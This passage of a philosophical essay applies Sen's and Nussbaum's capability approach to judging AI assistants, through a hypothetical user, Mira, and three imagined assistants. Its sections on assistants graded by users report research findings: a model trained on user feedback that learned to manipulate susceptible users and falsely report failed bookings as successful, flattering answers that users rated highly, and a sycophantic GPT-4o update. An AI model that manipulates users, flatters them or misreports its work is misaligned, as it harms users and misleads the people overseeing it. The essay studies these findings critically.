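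The comparison is striking but has weaknesses. It comes from a single place just after a famine, which may have killed the frailest people. The widows were also probably younger on average, because husbands were often much older than their wives and widows seldom remarried. The answers alone can't establish how healthy either group was.

*Health* (Sen 2002), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, compares rates of reported illness in Kerala, Bihar and the United States. Kerala, with a life expectancy of about 74 years and the highest literacy in India, also had by far the country's highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, with poor schools and medical services, had among the lowest. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans, disease by disease. If these reports were the measure of health, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three. Sen attributes this pattern to schooling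 and access to doctors, which make people better at recognising illness. He still accepts self-reports of sensations such as pain, which he thinks no outside observer can sensibly contradict.

Sen expected poorer and less educated people to report less illness because deprivation would keep them from noticing it. Subramanian and colleagues tested this in 2009 with national surveys from 1995 to 2004 and found the opposite, according to a summary by Srinivasan and colleagues. The odds of reporting any illness were about 1.5 times as high for people with no formal education as for people with more schooling, and the odds of reporting sickness in the previous 15 days were about 2.5 times as high. Srinivasan and colleagues then analysed a national survey from the first half of 2014 and also found more reported illness among people of lower social and economic status.

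Other findings support him:

- In a study of Kerala that Srinivasan and colleagues describe, people in the highest spending group were 41% more likely to report illness than those in the lowest.
- A conference abstract, *Is the “good” self-reported health of Paniya tribes (Wayanad, Kerala, India) misleading?*, compares a very poor community with its neighbours. Only 19% of the Paniyas reported poor health, against 24% of the others, although 84% of Paniya households were below the poverty line, against 38%.
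- Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports with diagnostic tests on the same individuals. The reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease.

Much of the conflict disappears once we separate the direction of a difference from its size. Suppose 60% of poor people and 20% of rich people are ill, and that the poor report half of their illnesses while the rich report all of theirs. A survey would then find illness in 30% of the poor and 20% of the rich. The poor still appear sicker, but the gap is a quarter of its true size. A health service that relied on these reports would rightly favour the poor but give them too little. The national results therefore count against the strong claim that deprivation generally reverses the ranking, but they are consistent with the weaker claim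 that it hides part of the loss. The evidence from the Paniyas suggests that reversals occur in some places.

The surveys also measure something slightly different from adaptation. Hypertension usually has no symptoms, so someone who has never seen a doctor may not know she has it. A blood pressure test would tell her, and not knowing is little evidence that she has lowered her hopes. Another difficulty is that a relative often answers for the sick person. *‘In general, how do you feel today?’* defends self-rated health and points out that people's perceptions still matter to a health service because they influence whether people seek treatment.

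### Whether people get used to poverty and disability

Surveys that question the same people every year test adaptation better, because they show how satisfaction changes after a loss. Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi followed almost 54,000 people in Germany from 1985 to 2012 for *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016). Life satisfaction fell when people became poor and fell further the poorer they were. It showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor.

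The evidence on disability is more mixed. The psychologist Richard Lucas (2007) used panel data to follow 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain who became disabled. Their happiness dropped by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations, and they adapted little in the following years. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), also using British panel data, estimated that people recover between 30% and 50% of the initial loss, depending on the severity of the disability.

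These results are evidence against the view that people simply get used to hardship. In Germany, a measure of satisfaction would have identified the poor quite well. But the panels mostly follow people who had known something better, in rich countries where they could see others living well. They are weaker evidence about someone like Jayamma, whose expectations formed in hardship. Studying cases like hers requires data from before and after people's options improved, and it is hard to find people who began with so few options and then gained many.

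### Assistants whose users grade them

In the three-step argument, people's expectations result from their circumstances, but an AI assistant can also change expectations directly. In the earlier example, Tom manages six activities and expects ten. An assistant that helps him manage two more raises his satisfaction from 60% to 80%. One that persuades him to expect only six raises it to 100% without helping him do anything more. If developers train the assistant on his satisfaction, they reward the persuasion more than the help.

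There is some evidence that people approve of conversations that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The paper calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

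A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

- Reality distortion: at the severe end, the assistant confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands over moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
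- Action distortion: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, for example by sending messages that the assistant wrote for a partner.

More than 95% of the second model's ratings came within one level of a human's.

Even the most common type of severe potential, reality distortion, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. The researchers also found signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message she had sent or acting on a false belief. Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret something often don't come back to tell the chatbot.

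Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average on all three scales. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values, but still above average where users had come to believe something false. Most of the users who had come to believe something false never showed regret.

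The ratings don't show that users prefer disempowering answers. People chose whether to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The data also don't show that Claude changed anyone's preferences, because the researchers could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the year, but a change in who gave feedback may explain part of the rise.

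The definition is also narrow for Sen's purposes, because it covers whether people's beliefs, judgements and actions go wrong in a particular situation and leaves out most losses of skill. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered by this definition. If Mira forgets how to cook and is content with that, the method would probably record nothing. It is likely to miss the people who have adapted most completely, because they have the least regret.

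### Training on approval

To examine whether training on approval would make assistants more disempowering, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (their term for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. As the preference model selected its highest-scoring answers from larger and larger samples, the share of disempowering answers barely changed. On these artificial prompts, the preference model neither rewarded nor discouraged disempowerment much. It did better than raw user ratings might suggest, but offered little protection.

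In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy and booking travel. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded that, and to claim that bookings had succeeded when they had failed. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, it learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. A test on average users would therefore have missed the problem. Adding safety training or filtering out bad examples helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

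This is the clearest demonstration of the mechanism, although the researchers designed the simulated users to be susceptible and to give feedback accordingly. The closest thing to a test with real users happened by accident, when OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. After withdrawing it, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. Users in early trials had seemed to like the model. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed.

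Experiments suggest that such approval is weak evidence of benefit. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on personal conflicts with about 1,600 participants. In one, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated the answers as better and trusted the model more. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of longer-term effects, in which researchers found no discernible lasting benefit to well-being from talking to an AI system.

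### Momentary approval and considered preference

A defender of preferences can accept nearly all of this. A thumbs up records what someone thought of a conversation at the time, but developers could ask her a month later whether she would do the same again. The low ratings for regretted messages suggest that people's later preferences can catch such mistakes. Sen also relies on considered judgement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his objections to welfarism is that it considers how people feel about their lives but ignores how they value them on reflection.

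Asking later works less well for the users who came away with false beliefs, since most still held those beliefs and would presumably approve again. They need the facts before being asked, which is the familiar argument for informed preferences. Jayamma's case is harder, because she would be reflecting on the only life she has known. But Sen says that political movements and paid work outside the home can sharply change how women see their own interests. That is a stronger reason to give people more experience of the alternatives before relying on their stated preferences than to stop asking them.

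The evidence therefore seems strong against using momentary approval as a training signal, but much weaker against using considered preferences. Poor people in the German panel kept reporting that their lives were worse, and poorer people in the national Indian surveys reported more illness, so people who have lived with few options do notice much of what they lack.

The defence is less convincing when the assistant influences the reflection itself, and the endorsement test in Anthropic's constitution has the same problem. Suppose Serve has run Mira's household for a year and has been her main source of information about what someone in her condition can do. If she endorses the arrangement, her endorsement will partly reflect what Serve has told her, and asking her more carefully won't remove that influence. Serve could persuade her that she doesn't want to make her own breakfast, but that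 wouldn't show whether she can. A month with Enable might remove Serve's influence, because she would find out whether she can.

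## Functionings, capabilities and the set of lives open to a person

Whether Mira can make her own breakfast depends on her eyesight, her hands, her kitchen and the help she can get. Sen based his alternative to utility on facts like these. He introduced the idea in his 1979 lecture and formalized it in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). In a passage from the book quoted in Understanding Society's *Sen on well being* (2011), he argues that a person's well-being depends on the life they lead, including what they manage to do and be.

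A functioning is something a person does or is, such as reading, moving around or being well nourished. A person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings she could achieve, and she lives one of them.

### From goods to functionings

Saith (2001), in *Capabilities*, explains the model with a person who owns a sack of rice and a bicycle:

1. The goods have characteristics that don't depend on who owns them. Rice provides nutrition and a bicycle provides transport.
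2. The owner uses the goods in some way. He might eat the rice and cycle, or eat the rice and leave the bicycle in the shed.
3. Each way of using them results in a combination of functionings. If he cycles, he gets about but burns off some of what he eats, so he is moderately nourished. If he doesn't, he is well nourished but stays where he is.
4. His capability set contains both combinations.

The economist Schokkaert, in *The capabilities approach*, sets out Sen's notation. Let $x_i$ stand for the goods of person $i$, $c(x_i)$ for their characteristics, and $f_i$ for one way in which the person can turn those characteristics into functionings. The resulting functionings are

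$$b_i = f_i(c(x_i)).$$

Most people can use their goods in more than one way and could have obtained different goods. If $F_i$ is the set of ways of using goods that are open to the person, and $X_i$ the set of bundles of goods within reach, the capability set is

$$Q_i(X_i) = \{\, f_i(c(x_i)) : f_i \in F_i,\; x_i \in X_i \,\}.$$

Saith's cyclist has one bundle of goods and two ways of using it, so his set contains two combinations of functionings. If he could swap the bicycle for a radio, the set would gain a combination in which he stays at home and follows the news. Sen also includes a valuation $v_i$, which ranks combinations by how good it is to live that way but may leave some pairs unranked.

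In the notation, $c$ has no subscript because rice is equally nutritious whoever owns it, but $f_i$ differs from person to person. A conversion factor is a condition that determines what a person can do with a resource. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes personal, social and environmental factors. A bicycle gives little mobility to someone who never learned to ride, to a woman whose neighbours won't tolerate women cycling, or to anyone who lives where the roads are impassable.

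Because of conversion factors, a person with a higher income can have a lower standard of living. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, describes two poor people, one of whom has more money and eats more but is more undernourished, because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen thinks this person's standard of living is obviously lower.

Sen used the same reasoning in a political argument about poverty. In 1984 Rhodes Boyson, the British minister for social security, ridiculed the idea of relative poverty by pointing out that Americans on the poverty line earned more than 50 times the average Indian income. Sen replied with Adam Smith's example of being able to appear in public without shame. The clothes and shoes this takes depend on what other people wear, so the same ability costs more in a richer country. Someone can therefore lack it on an income that would be ample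 elsewhere. Being well nourished, by contrast, takes roughly the same food in both places.

### Opportunities on paper and opportunities that exclude each other

A capability is a real opportunity, so a legal right isn't enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a woman has the right to vote but lacks the capability, because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no means of getting there. A woman who lives next door to the polling station but risks a beating if she goes in also lacks the capability.

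The set also has to consist of combinations of functionings. The encyclopedia describes a poor single parent who could take a job with long hours, which would pay for the family's food, or stay at home and look after the children properly. She can do either but not both, and a list of her separate abilities wouldn't show this.

Other people's choices create a similar problem. Two spouses may each be able to take a demanding job as long as the other looks after the baby. An evaluator who examined them one at a time would credit both with an opportunity that only one can take.

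### Mira's three capability sets

Suppose two functionings matter for Mira, outings and reading. Each has a level from 0 (none) to 3 (as much as a neighbour with good legs and eyes manages). Being read to counts as reading. Serve takes her out on set days and reads aloud to her every evening. Enable steadies her on walks and enlarges print, but she tires, so more walking leaves her less energy for reading, and more reading leaves her less for walking. Gadgets supplies devices she can barely operate.

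| Assistant | Combinations open to Mira, as (outings, reading) |
|---|---|
| Serve | (2,3) |
| Enable | (2,2), (3,1), (1,3) |
| Gadgets | (1,1), (1,0), (0,1), (0,0) |

With Enable, Mira can reach level 3 in outings or level 3 in reading, but not both together. Scoring the two abilities separately would wrongly count (3,3) as open to her. Serve's one combination is at least as good on both counts as two of Enable's, (2,2) and (1,3), but it gives her fewer outings than (3,1). Gadgets offers the most combinations, but they are the worst. Whether Enable's set is better than Serve's depends on how much outings matter compared with reading and on how much it matters to have a choice.

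The example treats Serve's routine as fixed. In practice Mira could probably refuse to go out on a wet day, which would add worse combinations to Serve's set but no better ones.

The assistants are resources, and the table describes what Mira can do with them. A neighbour with strong legs and good eyes might reach (3,3) using the same devices that leave Mira at (1,1).

Capability sets also avoid part of the problem with measures of satisfaction. If Serve persuaded Mira that she didn't care for outings, her satisfaction would rise but her set would stay the same. If a year of being driven everywhere weakened her legs, the set that Enable could offer her would shrink, even if she didn't mind. Fear is harder to classify, because an evaluator has to decide whether a walk to the shops is open to Mira if she could manage it with Enable but is too afraid of falling to try. If fear counts as a personal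 conversion factor, like weak legs, then an assistant that frightens her shrinks her set. If it doesn't, her set includes walks that she will never take.

### Fasting and starving

Sen's standard argument for considering the whole set of lives open to a person, and not only the life the person ends up living, compares two people who are equally undernourished. One is too poor to buy food, while the other can afford it but fasts for religious reasons. Only the person who fasts could have been well nourished. Most people would say that only the starving person has a claim to help.

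The comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because the two lives differ in other ways. The person who fasts is carrying out a religious duty and can stop tomorrow. An evaluator who listed all the functionings of both people, not just their nourishment, would find the two people unequal without considering options they didn't take.

In a cleaner example from Sen, you can choose among four ways of living, A, B, C and D, and you choose A. Then B, C and D become unavailable, but you can go on living exactly as before. Sen says only that it is "not absurd" to think your standard of living has fallen somewhat. A sceptic can reply that the other options were useful only in case you changed your mind, so if you were certain never to do so, you have lost nothing. The example doesn't refute the sceptic, but it isolates the disagreement, which is whether having a choice is good for a person apart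 from what she might later do with it.

Sen also suggests counting the choice as part of the functioning. Choosing A when B is available is then a different functioning from having A as the only option, and he calls functionings described this way "refined". Fasting is a refined functioning because it means going hungry when one could eat. Schokkaert mentions a variant in which an evaluator keeps nourishment as it is and adds a separate functioning, exercising choice over what one eats. Either way, the evaluator can compare the lives people actually live and still distinguish someone who fasts from someone who has no food. Marc Fleurbaey has defended refined functionings against measuring capabilities alone.

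Functionings are also easier to observe. A nurse can check whether Mira went out last week, but would need much more information to establish all the outings she could have had. Sen and Nussbaum still usually prefer capabilities as the goal of public policy, because a government that provides opportunities leaves people to choose their own way of life. This argument has less force for people who can't make the relevant choices, such as infants or people with advanced dementia. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports general agreement that others should ensure such people are actually fed and healthy.

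### Well-being and agency

People also pursue goals other than their own well-being. Sen's 1984 lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, treat well-being and agency as two ways of looking at a person, neither reducible to the other. Agency concerns whatever the person has set out to achieve. Sen combines this distinction with the one between achieving something and being free to achieve it. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* describes the result as a four-part grid.

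Suppose the town plans to close the library, and Mira wants to spend the winter collecting signatures to save it, although standing in the cold hurts her knees.

| | Achievement | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | How well her own life goes, including her knees | How good a life she could have |
| Agency | How far she succeeds in her aims, including saving the library | Which aims she is in a position to pursue |

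Someone who ruins her knees saving a library has achieved a good deal as an agent but has reduced her own well-being. Sen's example is someone who gives up his life for a cause. A person can also have more freedom than her neighbour and still live less well, because she uses it badly or uses it to help others.

Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment to decide which acts belong to a person's well-being. If the closure would distress Mira so much that campaigning against it leaves her better off overall, she acts from sympathy, and the campaign promotes her well-being. If she campaigns even though it leaves her worse off, she acts from commitment. Commitment is one reason Sen doesn't accept choices as evidence of well-being, since people do things for their football team or their great aunt that leave them worse off.

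The four quantities can conflict. An assistant that discouraged Mira from going out in the cold would probably protect her well-being while reducing her freedom to pursue her own aims. A capability set made up of functionings that are good for her, such as outings and reading, measures her well-being freedom. That measure would not fall if she could no longer campaign, unless someone had included campaigning among the functionings.

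### How capabilities differ from other measures

Sen developed the idea partly in opposition to Rawls, who measured advantage by a person's share of "primary goods", which are things any rational person would want, such as rights, liberties, income and wealth. In the 1979 lecture Sen called this a kind of fetishism, because it considers only the goods themselves. By Rawls's measure, a disabled man with an average income gets neither more nor less on account of his disability. Rawls worried that hard cases distract our moral judgement by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen answered that differences in need are too common to count as hard cases, because health, body size, climate and working conditions vary from person to person.

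That seems right as a point about measuring how well people are doing, but it doesn't refute Rawls's theory as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that primary goods are one part of a theory of political justice, while capabilities are a general measure of well-being and the freedom to achieve it. The two therefore serve partly different purposes.

Happiness still counts in Sen's account, as one functioning among others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person without legs who finds a bicycle delightful. An evaluator can record both her delight and her lack of transport.

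Sen distinguishes desiring something from valuing it, which he thinks takes reflection. A person can sensibly explain desiring something by saying that they value it, but the reverse explains very little. People who have lowered their desires to match their prospects may still value what they have stopped wanting. Mira's preference for Serve may therefore be a poor guide both to what she could do and to how she values the life that Serve gives her.

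The capability approach is closest to objective list theories of well-being, which hold that certain things, such as knowledge, health and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. An evaluator who counts Mira's reading whether or not she enjoys it takes a similar view. But most objective lists consist of things that benefit a person only if she has them, while a capability is something she can leave unused. Sen's general framework also doesn't specify what goes on the list. If someone draws up the list without consulting the people concerned, the capability approach becomes much more like an objective list theory.

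In *Sen is not a capability theorist*, Baujard and Gilardone (2015) reject the idea that Sen replaces utility with capability. They argue that a theory in which social welfare depends only on people's capability levels applies formal welfarism to capabilities. Such a theory has the same structure as the ones Sen criticised, with capability levels in place of utility.

Ann's case supports them. In Flood, water has ruined the room where she took classes, and in Ban the town excludes her from them. She cannot attend in either case, so an evaluator who records only whether she can attend must treat the two as equal, just as a welfarist does. In the 1979 lecture Sen called equality of basic capabilities only a partial guide, even to the part of morality that concerns equality. Women tend to live longer than men for largely biological reasons, so a health service could make life expectancy more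 equal by favouring men. Sen thinks this would be unfair, even though it would equalise an important capability.

### Nussbaum's central capabilities

Nussbaum went further than Sen by saying which capabilities matter most. She lists ten:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, which includes planning one's own life
- affiliation with other people
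- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

Nussbaum argues that without each of ten central capabilities, a life is too impoverished to be worthy of human dignity. She thinks governments should guarantee all ten to every citizen up to a threshold and write them into their constitutions, though each country can interpret them in its own way. She regards the ten as incommensurable, so a government can't make up for a shortfall in one by providing more of another. She deliberately leaves open what justice requires once everyone has reached the thresholds.

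In *Women and Human Development* Nussbaum also distinguishes three types of capability. Basic capabilities are the innate equipment from which people develop more advanced ones, such as a newborn's capacity for language. Internal capabilities are developed abilities, such as reading and forming political opinions. Combined capabilities are internal capabilities together with the outside conditions that allow people to use them. A dissident in a police state may be an excellent speaker and still lack the combined capability for political speech, because the police would arrest them for it. Nussbaum's central capabilities are combined ones, so teaching people skills is not enough to secure them.

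Sen uses "basic capabilities" in another sense, for the ability to do certain elementary things up to a minimal level, such as meeting one's nutritional needs. He uses these abilities to identify poverty. A starving adult lacks a basic capability in Sen's sense but may have all of them in Nussbaum's.

Sen and Nussbaum disagree mainly about her list of central capabilities. Sen refuses to endorse "one pre-determined canonical list of capabilities, chosen by theorists" without public discussion, because he thinks the people concerned should decide. Nussbaum replies that her list is open to revision and that people with different outlooks could agree on it. Her theory of justice sets minimum entitlements, whereas Sen wants to compare arrangements and find the less unjust one, which doesn't require a picture of a perfectly just society. Nussbaum also does without Sen's separate category of agency,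 since she thinks the distinction between capability and functioning is enough.

For a designer, Nussbaum's version has the advantage of being definite. Her account of affiliation includes protection from discrimination and humiliation, so Ann has a complaint in Ban that she lacks in Flood. But her list distinguishes the two cases only because she included that protection.

### Whether harmful abilities count

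Being able to beat one's wife without consequences is, in a plain sense, an ability to do something. Sen often speaks of functionings that people "have reason to value", which seems to exclude this ability. Others, including Ingrid Robeyns and Morten Fibieger Byskov, prefer to define a capability neutrally, as the freedom to do or be something, whether good, bad or trivial.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two arguments for the neutral definition. First, the value of a set may depend partly on the bad things it allows, such as murder or pollution, and an evaluator can't take these into account if the definition excludes them. Second, researchers need to study harmful abilities. A survey of domestic violence, for instance, might have to establish how many husbands are in a position to commit it.

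The value of other abilities depends on circumstances. Being able to care for a relative can be rewarding, but it can also become a burden that society expects women in particular to carry. Sen saw in 1985 that this creates a formal problem, because if more of something is sometimes better and sometimes worse, a life with more of one valued thing and no less of any other is not necessarily better. He thought most such cases would disappear on closer analysis, because the thing is usually only a means to something else.

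The neutral definition seems better for describing what people can do, and its supporters agree that a theory with a particular purpose may still have to select the abilities that count. A defender of the value-laden definition can reply that this only moves the selection from the definition to the theory. That is true, but the move matters in practice because someone then has to make the selection openly. Suppose a fourth assistant could raise Mira's reading from 2 to 3 by opening her neighbours' letters. A designer who assumed that every capability is valuable might add the extra reading to her score without noticing where it came from.

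## Who decides which functionings count, and how much

Comparing Serve with Enable requires a decision about how much outings matter relative to reading. Suppose an evaluator gives outings a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, gives reading the remaining $1-w$, and judges each assistant by the best life it makes available to Mira. Serve's one combination, (2,3), is worth $2w + 3(1-w) = 3 - w$. Enable's (3,1) is worth $3w + (1-w) = 1 + 2w$, and its other two combinations are never worth more than Serve's. Serve is therefore better when

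$$3 - w > 1 + 2w, \quad \text{that is, when } w < \tfrac{2}{3},$$

and Enable is better when $w$ is above 2/3. An evaluator who thinks outings matter exactly twice as much as reading will find the two equally good.

Mira's capability sets are the same throughout. The assistant she gets depends on the valuation, which is the choice of functionings to count and the weight given to each.

### The relocation claim

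Someone who doubts that capabilities can settle the conflict between preference and well-being can argue as follows:

1. An AI system that pursues people's capabilities needs a valuation.
2. The valuation comes either from the preferences of the people concerned or from a theory of the good life.
3. If it comes from their preferences, the system inherits the faults of those preferences, which may be uninformed, adapted to hardship or shaped by the system itself.
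4. If it comes from a theory, the dispute about what well-being consists in returns, and the system may overrule the person it serves.

The conclusion is the relocation claim, that capability objectives move the conflict between preference and well-being into the valuation without removing it.

Economists raised a similar problem about Rawls, who needed to combine several primary goods into one index. Kenneth Arrow remarked in 1973 that this was in principle as difficult as comparing people's utilities, which Rawls had hoped to avoid. *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (Fleurbaey, 2006) describes how the philosopher Richard Arneson turned the remark into a dilemma in 1990. If the index uses the same weights for everybody, people with unusual preferences can complain that it judges their lives by someone else's conception of a good life. Judging them this way is a form of perfectionism,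 the view that some ways of living are better whatever people think of them. If the index uses each person's own weights, it seems to become a kind of welfarism.

Sen's first defence is that many comparisons don't need weights. One combination dominates another if it is at least as good in every dimension and better in at least one. Serve's (2,3) dominates everything Gadgets offers, and so does Enable's (2,2), so an evaluator can reject Gadgets without deciding how much outings matter. Sen also suggests accepting any ranking that holds under all plausible weights. If everyone who has thought about Mira's case puts $w$ between 0.3 and 0.6, they all favour Serve. He thinks this approach "can indeed take us quite a distance".

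Comparing options by dominance reduces how much of the valuation people have to agree on, but the evaluator still has to say which functionings count. Suppose we add a third functioning, deciding for oneself what to do each day, on which Gadgets scores 1 and Serve scores 0. Serve then no longer dominates Gadgets. A capability objective therefore needs a valuation, although a partial one is sometimes enough.

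### Public reasoning and Sugden's objection

Sen argues that the people affected should choose and weigh capabilities together through public discussion. They know their circumstances better than a theorist does, they can correct one another's mistakes, and they have more reason to accept a decision they helped to make. Public discussion also seems to be a source of values that the relocation claim leaves out, since a judgement that has survived public criticism is neither a raw preference nor a philosopher's theory.

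The difficulty is that Sen has never explained in detail how the process should work. His formula is that the relevant capabilities are those people "have reason to value", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three interpretations of it from Serene Khader and Stacy Kosko:

- Mira has reason to value outings if she has concluded, by her own reasoning, that they are valuable.
- She has reason to value them if she would value them after proper reflection or public deliberation.
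- She has reason to value them because they are valuable, even if she doesn't think so.

The first interpretation relies on her preferences and the last on a theory of the good life. Gasper (2002), in *Is Sen's Capability Approach an Adequate Basis for Considering Human Development?*, compares the formula to consumer sovereignty, the economic principle that consumers are the judges of what is good for them. He thinks Sen moves away from preferences and then readmits them, emphasizing informed and educated ones.

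Deliberation is the most promising of the three, but its result can differ from what a particular person wants. Suppose Mira's town deliberates fairly and settles on $w = 0.7$, while Mira, who took part, still thinks it should be 0.4. She gets Enable under the town's weight but would get Serve under her own. Public reasoning is a sensible way to decide whether the town should fund buses or large-print books, because everyone has to live with one decision. It is much less clear why public reasoning should decide how Mira spends her evenings.

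In *Welfare, Resources, and Capabilities*, his 1993 review of a book by Sen, Sugden doubted whether anyone could put the approach into practice given how much reasonable people disagree about the good life. He later turned this doubt into a liberal objection, arguing that if collective reasoning determines what people have reason to value, a government could take away opportunities people want on the ground that they have no reason to want them. Sugden prefers Mill's view that people should be free to act on whatever desires they have.

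Mozaffar Qizilbash replies in *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* that Sugden's objection succeeds against a narrow reading of Sen, which Sen would reject because it leaves too little room for liberty. The objection has less force against a broader reading, and against Nussbaum, who follows Mill in letting people act on their desires as long as they don't harm others. But Qizilbash adds that both Sen and Nussbaum see a danger of illiberal restrictions when people apply the approach. That danger seems real for AI assistants, since a designer who believed that users had no reason to value some option could leave it out.

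### Nussbaum's list

Nussbaum's list of central capabilities protects people whom public discussion might fail. Someone like Jayamma, who never expected a better-paid job, may not ask for one in a village meeting, and others may not ask on her behalf. The list entitles her to certain opportunities whether or not anyone asks.

Sen objected that the people concerned should decide which functionings count. Rutger Claassen replied in 2011 that such critics misunderstand what a philosopher does in proposing a list, since her fellow citizens remain free to reject it. His defence is reasonable for a philosopher, but a company that builds a list into an AI objective is in a different position, because its list takes effect without anyone else accepting it.

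Nussbaum uses thresholds instead of weights. If the minimum is level 2 for both outings and reading, Serve and Enable pass and Gadgets fails, but the choice between Serve and Enable stays open. If the minimum is 3 for outings and 1 for reading, only Enable passes. Somebody has to set these levels, and in Mira's case that can matter as much as choosing $w$. Serve's fixed routine might also fall short on practical reason, another capability on Nussbaum's list.

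### Fixed weights

The United Nations Development Programme took a more practical approach in 1990 with the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income with equal weights. Its great advantage is that anyone can see how it works. Gasper has many doubts about the theory behind it, but defends such simple indices as better than judging a country by its national income alone.

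The effect of equal weights depends on the units used to measure each functioning, so equal weights are not neutral. With $w = \tfrac{1}{2}$, Serve is worth 2.5 to Mira and Enable 2. If the evaluator had measured outings on a scale from 0 to 6 instead of 0 to 3, Serve's combination would be (4,3) and Enable's best would be (6,1), and the two would tie. The Human Development Index deals with this by rescaling each dimension between a fixed minimum and maximum, but the choice of limits then affects the result much as a weight would.

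The formula for combining functionings matters too. Adding them up gives a gain in one functioning the same value however little the person has of the others, but being able to read does little good for someone with no food. Since 2010 the Index has multiplied its components together and taken the cube root, which penalises a very low score on any of them. If we do the equivalent for Mira, multiplying $\text{outings}^{w}$ by $\text{reading}^{1-w}$, Enable is better only when $w$ exceeds about 0.73, because (3,1) is so unbalanced.

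Few people would claim that such weights express the truth about well-being. That isn't a problem for the Index, which exists to compare countries and prompt debate. But an AI assistant that acted on fixed weights would apply them to individuals, some of whom would have good reasons to weigh things differently.

### People's own preferences

The remaining option is to let each person's preferences set the weights. Arneson thought this would lead back to welfarism. The economist John Roemer replied that an index could match each person's ranking of her own possible lives without depending on her level of welfare, and Fleurbaey works out how to construct such an index.

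Imagine an index that says which of two people is better off, given their functionings and their preferences. Three conditions seem reasonable:

- Own ranking: if Mira prefers one life to another, she counts as better off in the life she prefers.
- No utility numbers: only the order of people's preferences matters, so it makes no difference if we double everyone's scores.
- Actual lives only: the index uses a person's score for the life she has and ignores how she scores other lives.

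Fleurbaey proves that no index can satisfy all three. Suppose Mira and Tom both have the combination (2,3). If only the order of their preferences matters, we may rescale their scores until both give (2,3) the same number. An index that ignores their scores for other lives must then count them as equally well off. The same goes for any other combination they share. But suppose Mira prefers (2,3) to (3,1) and Tom prefers (3,1) to (2,3). Mira is then better off with (2,3) than with (3,1), where she is as well off as Tom would be. Tom is better off with (3,1) than with (2,3), where he is as well off as Mira. Mira with (2,3) would therefore be better off than herself, which is impossible.

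A perfectionist index drops the requirement that people's own rankings count, while a welfarist index uses utility numbers. Fleurbaey proposes using people's preferences over lives they don't have, which he calls the fairness approach. One version uses equivalent income, the income at which a person would be just as satisfied as she is now if everything else in her life were at a fixed reference level.

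Suppose Mira and Tom each have £1,500 a month and equally weak legs, and the reference level is full mobility. To walk normally, Mira would give up at most £300 a month and Tom £700. Their equivalent incomes are therefore £1,200 and £800, and Tom counts as worse off because walking normally matters more to him. Fleurbaey (2016), in *Equivalent income*, argues that because this measure doesn't require measuring happiness, it is less vulnerable than reported satisfaction to adaptation and to differences in how people use a scale. That seems right for someone who has become cheerful about her weak legs but would still give up a great deal to walk normally.

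Equivalent income gives the wrong result for someone who has stopped wanting to walk. She would give up no income to be able to walk, so her equivalent income would be the full £1,500 and she would count as better off than Mira. The scores also depend on the reference level. If it were weak legs instead of full mobility, Mira and Tom would both score £1,500. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012), in *Behavioral Fair Social Choice*, discuss a further problem, that behavioural economics has cast doubt on whether people have consistent and stable preferences. If Tom's answer is £800 on Monday and £1,100 on Friday, it is hard to say which figure to use.

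Fleurbaey shows that using people's own weights need not be welfarist, so Arneson's dilemma, as he stated it, is not a real one. The relocation claim still holds, because it rests on the concern that preferences may be mistaken or distorted, and the fairness approach does not correct them. In a choice that affects only Mira, the fairness approach follows her ranking and gives her Serve.

### Pattanaik and Xu on differing values

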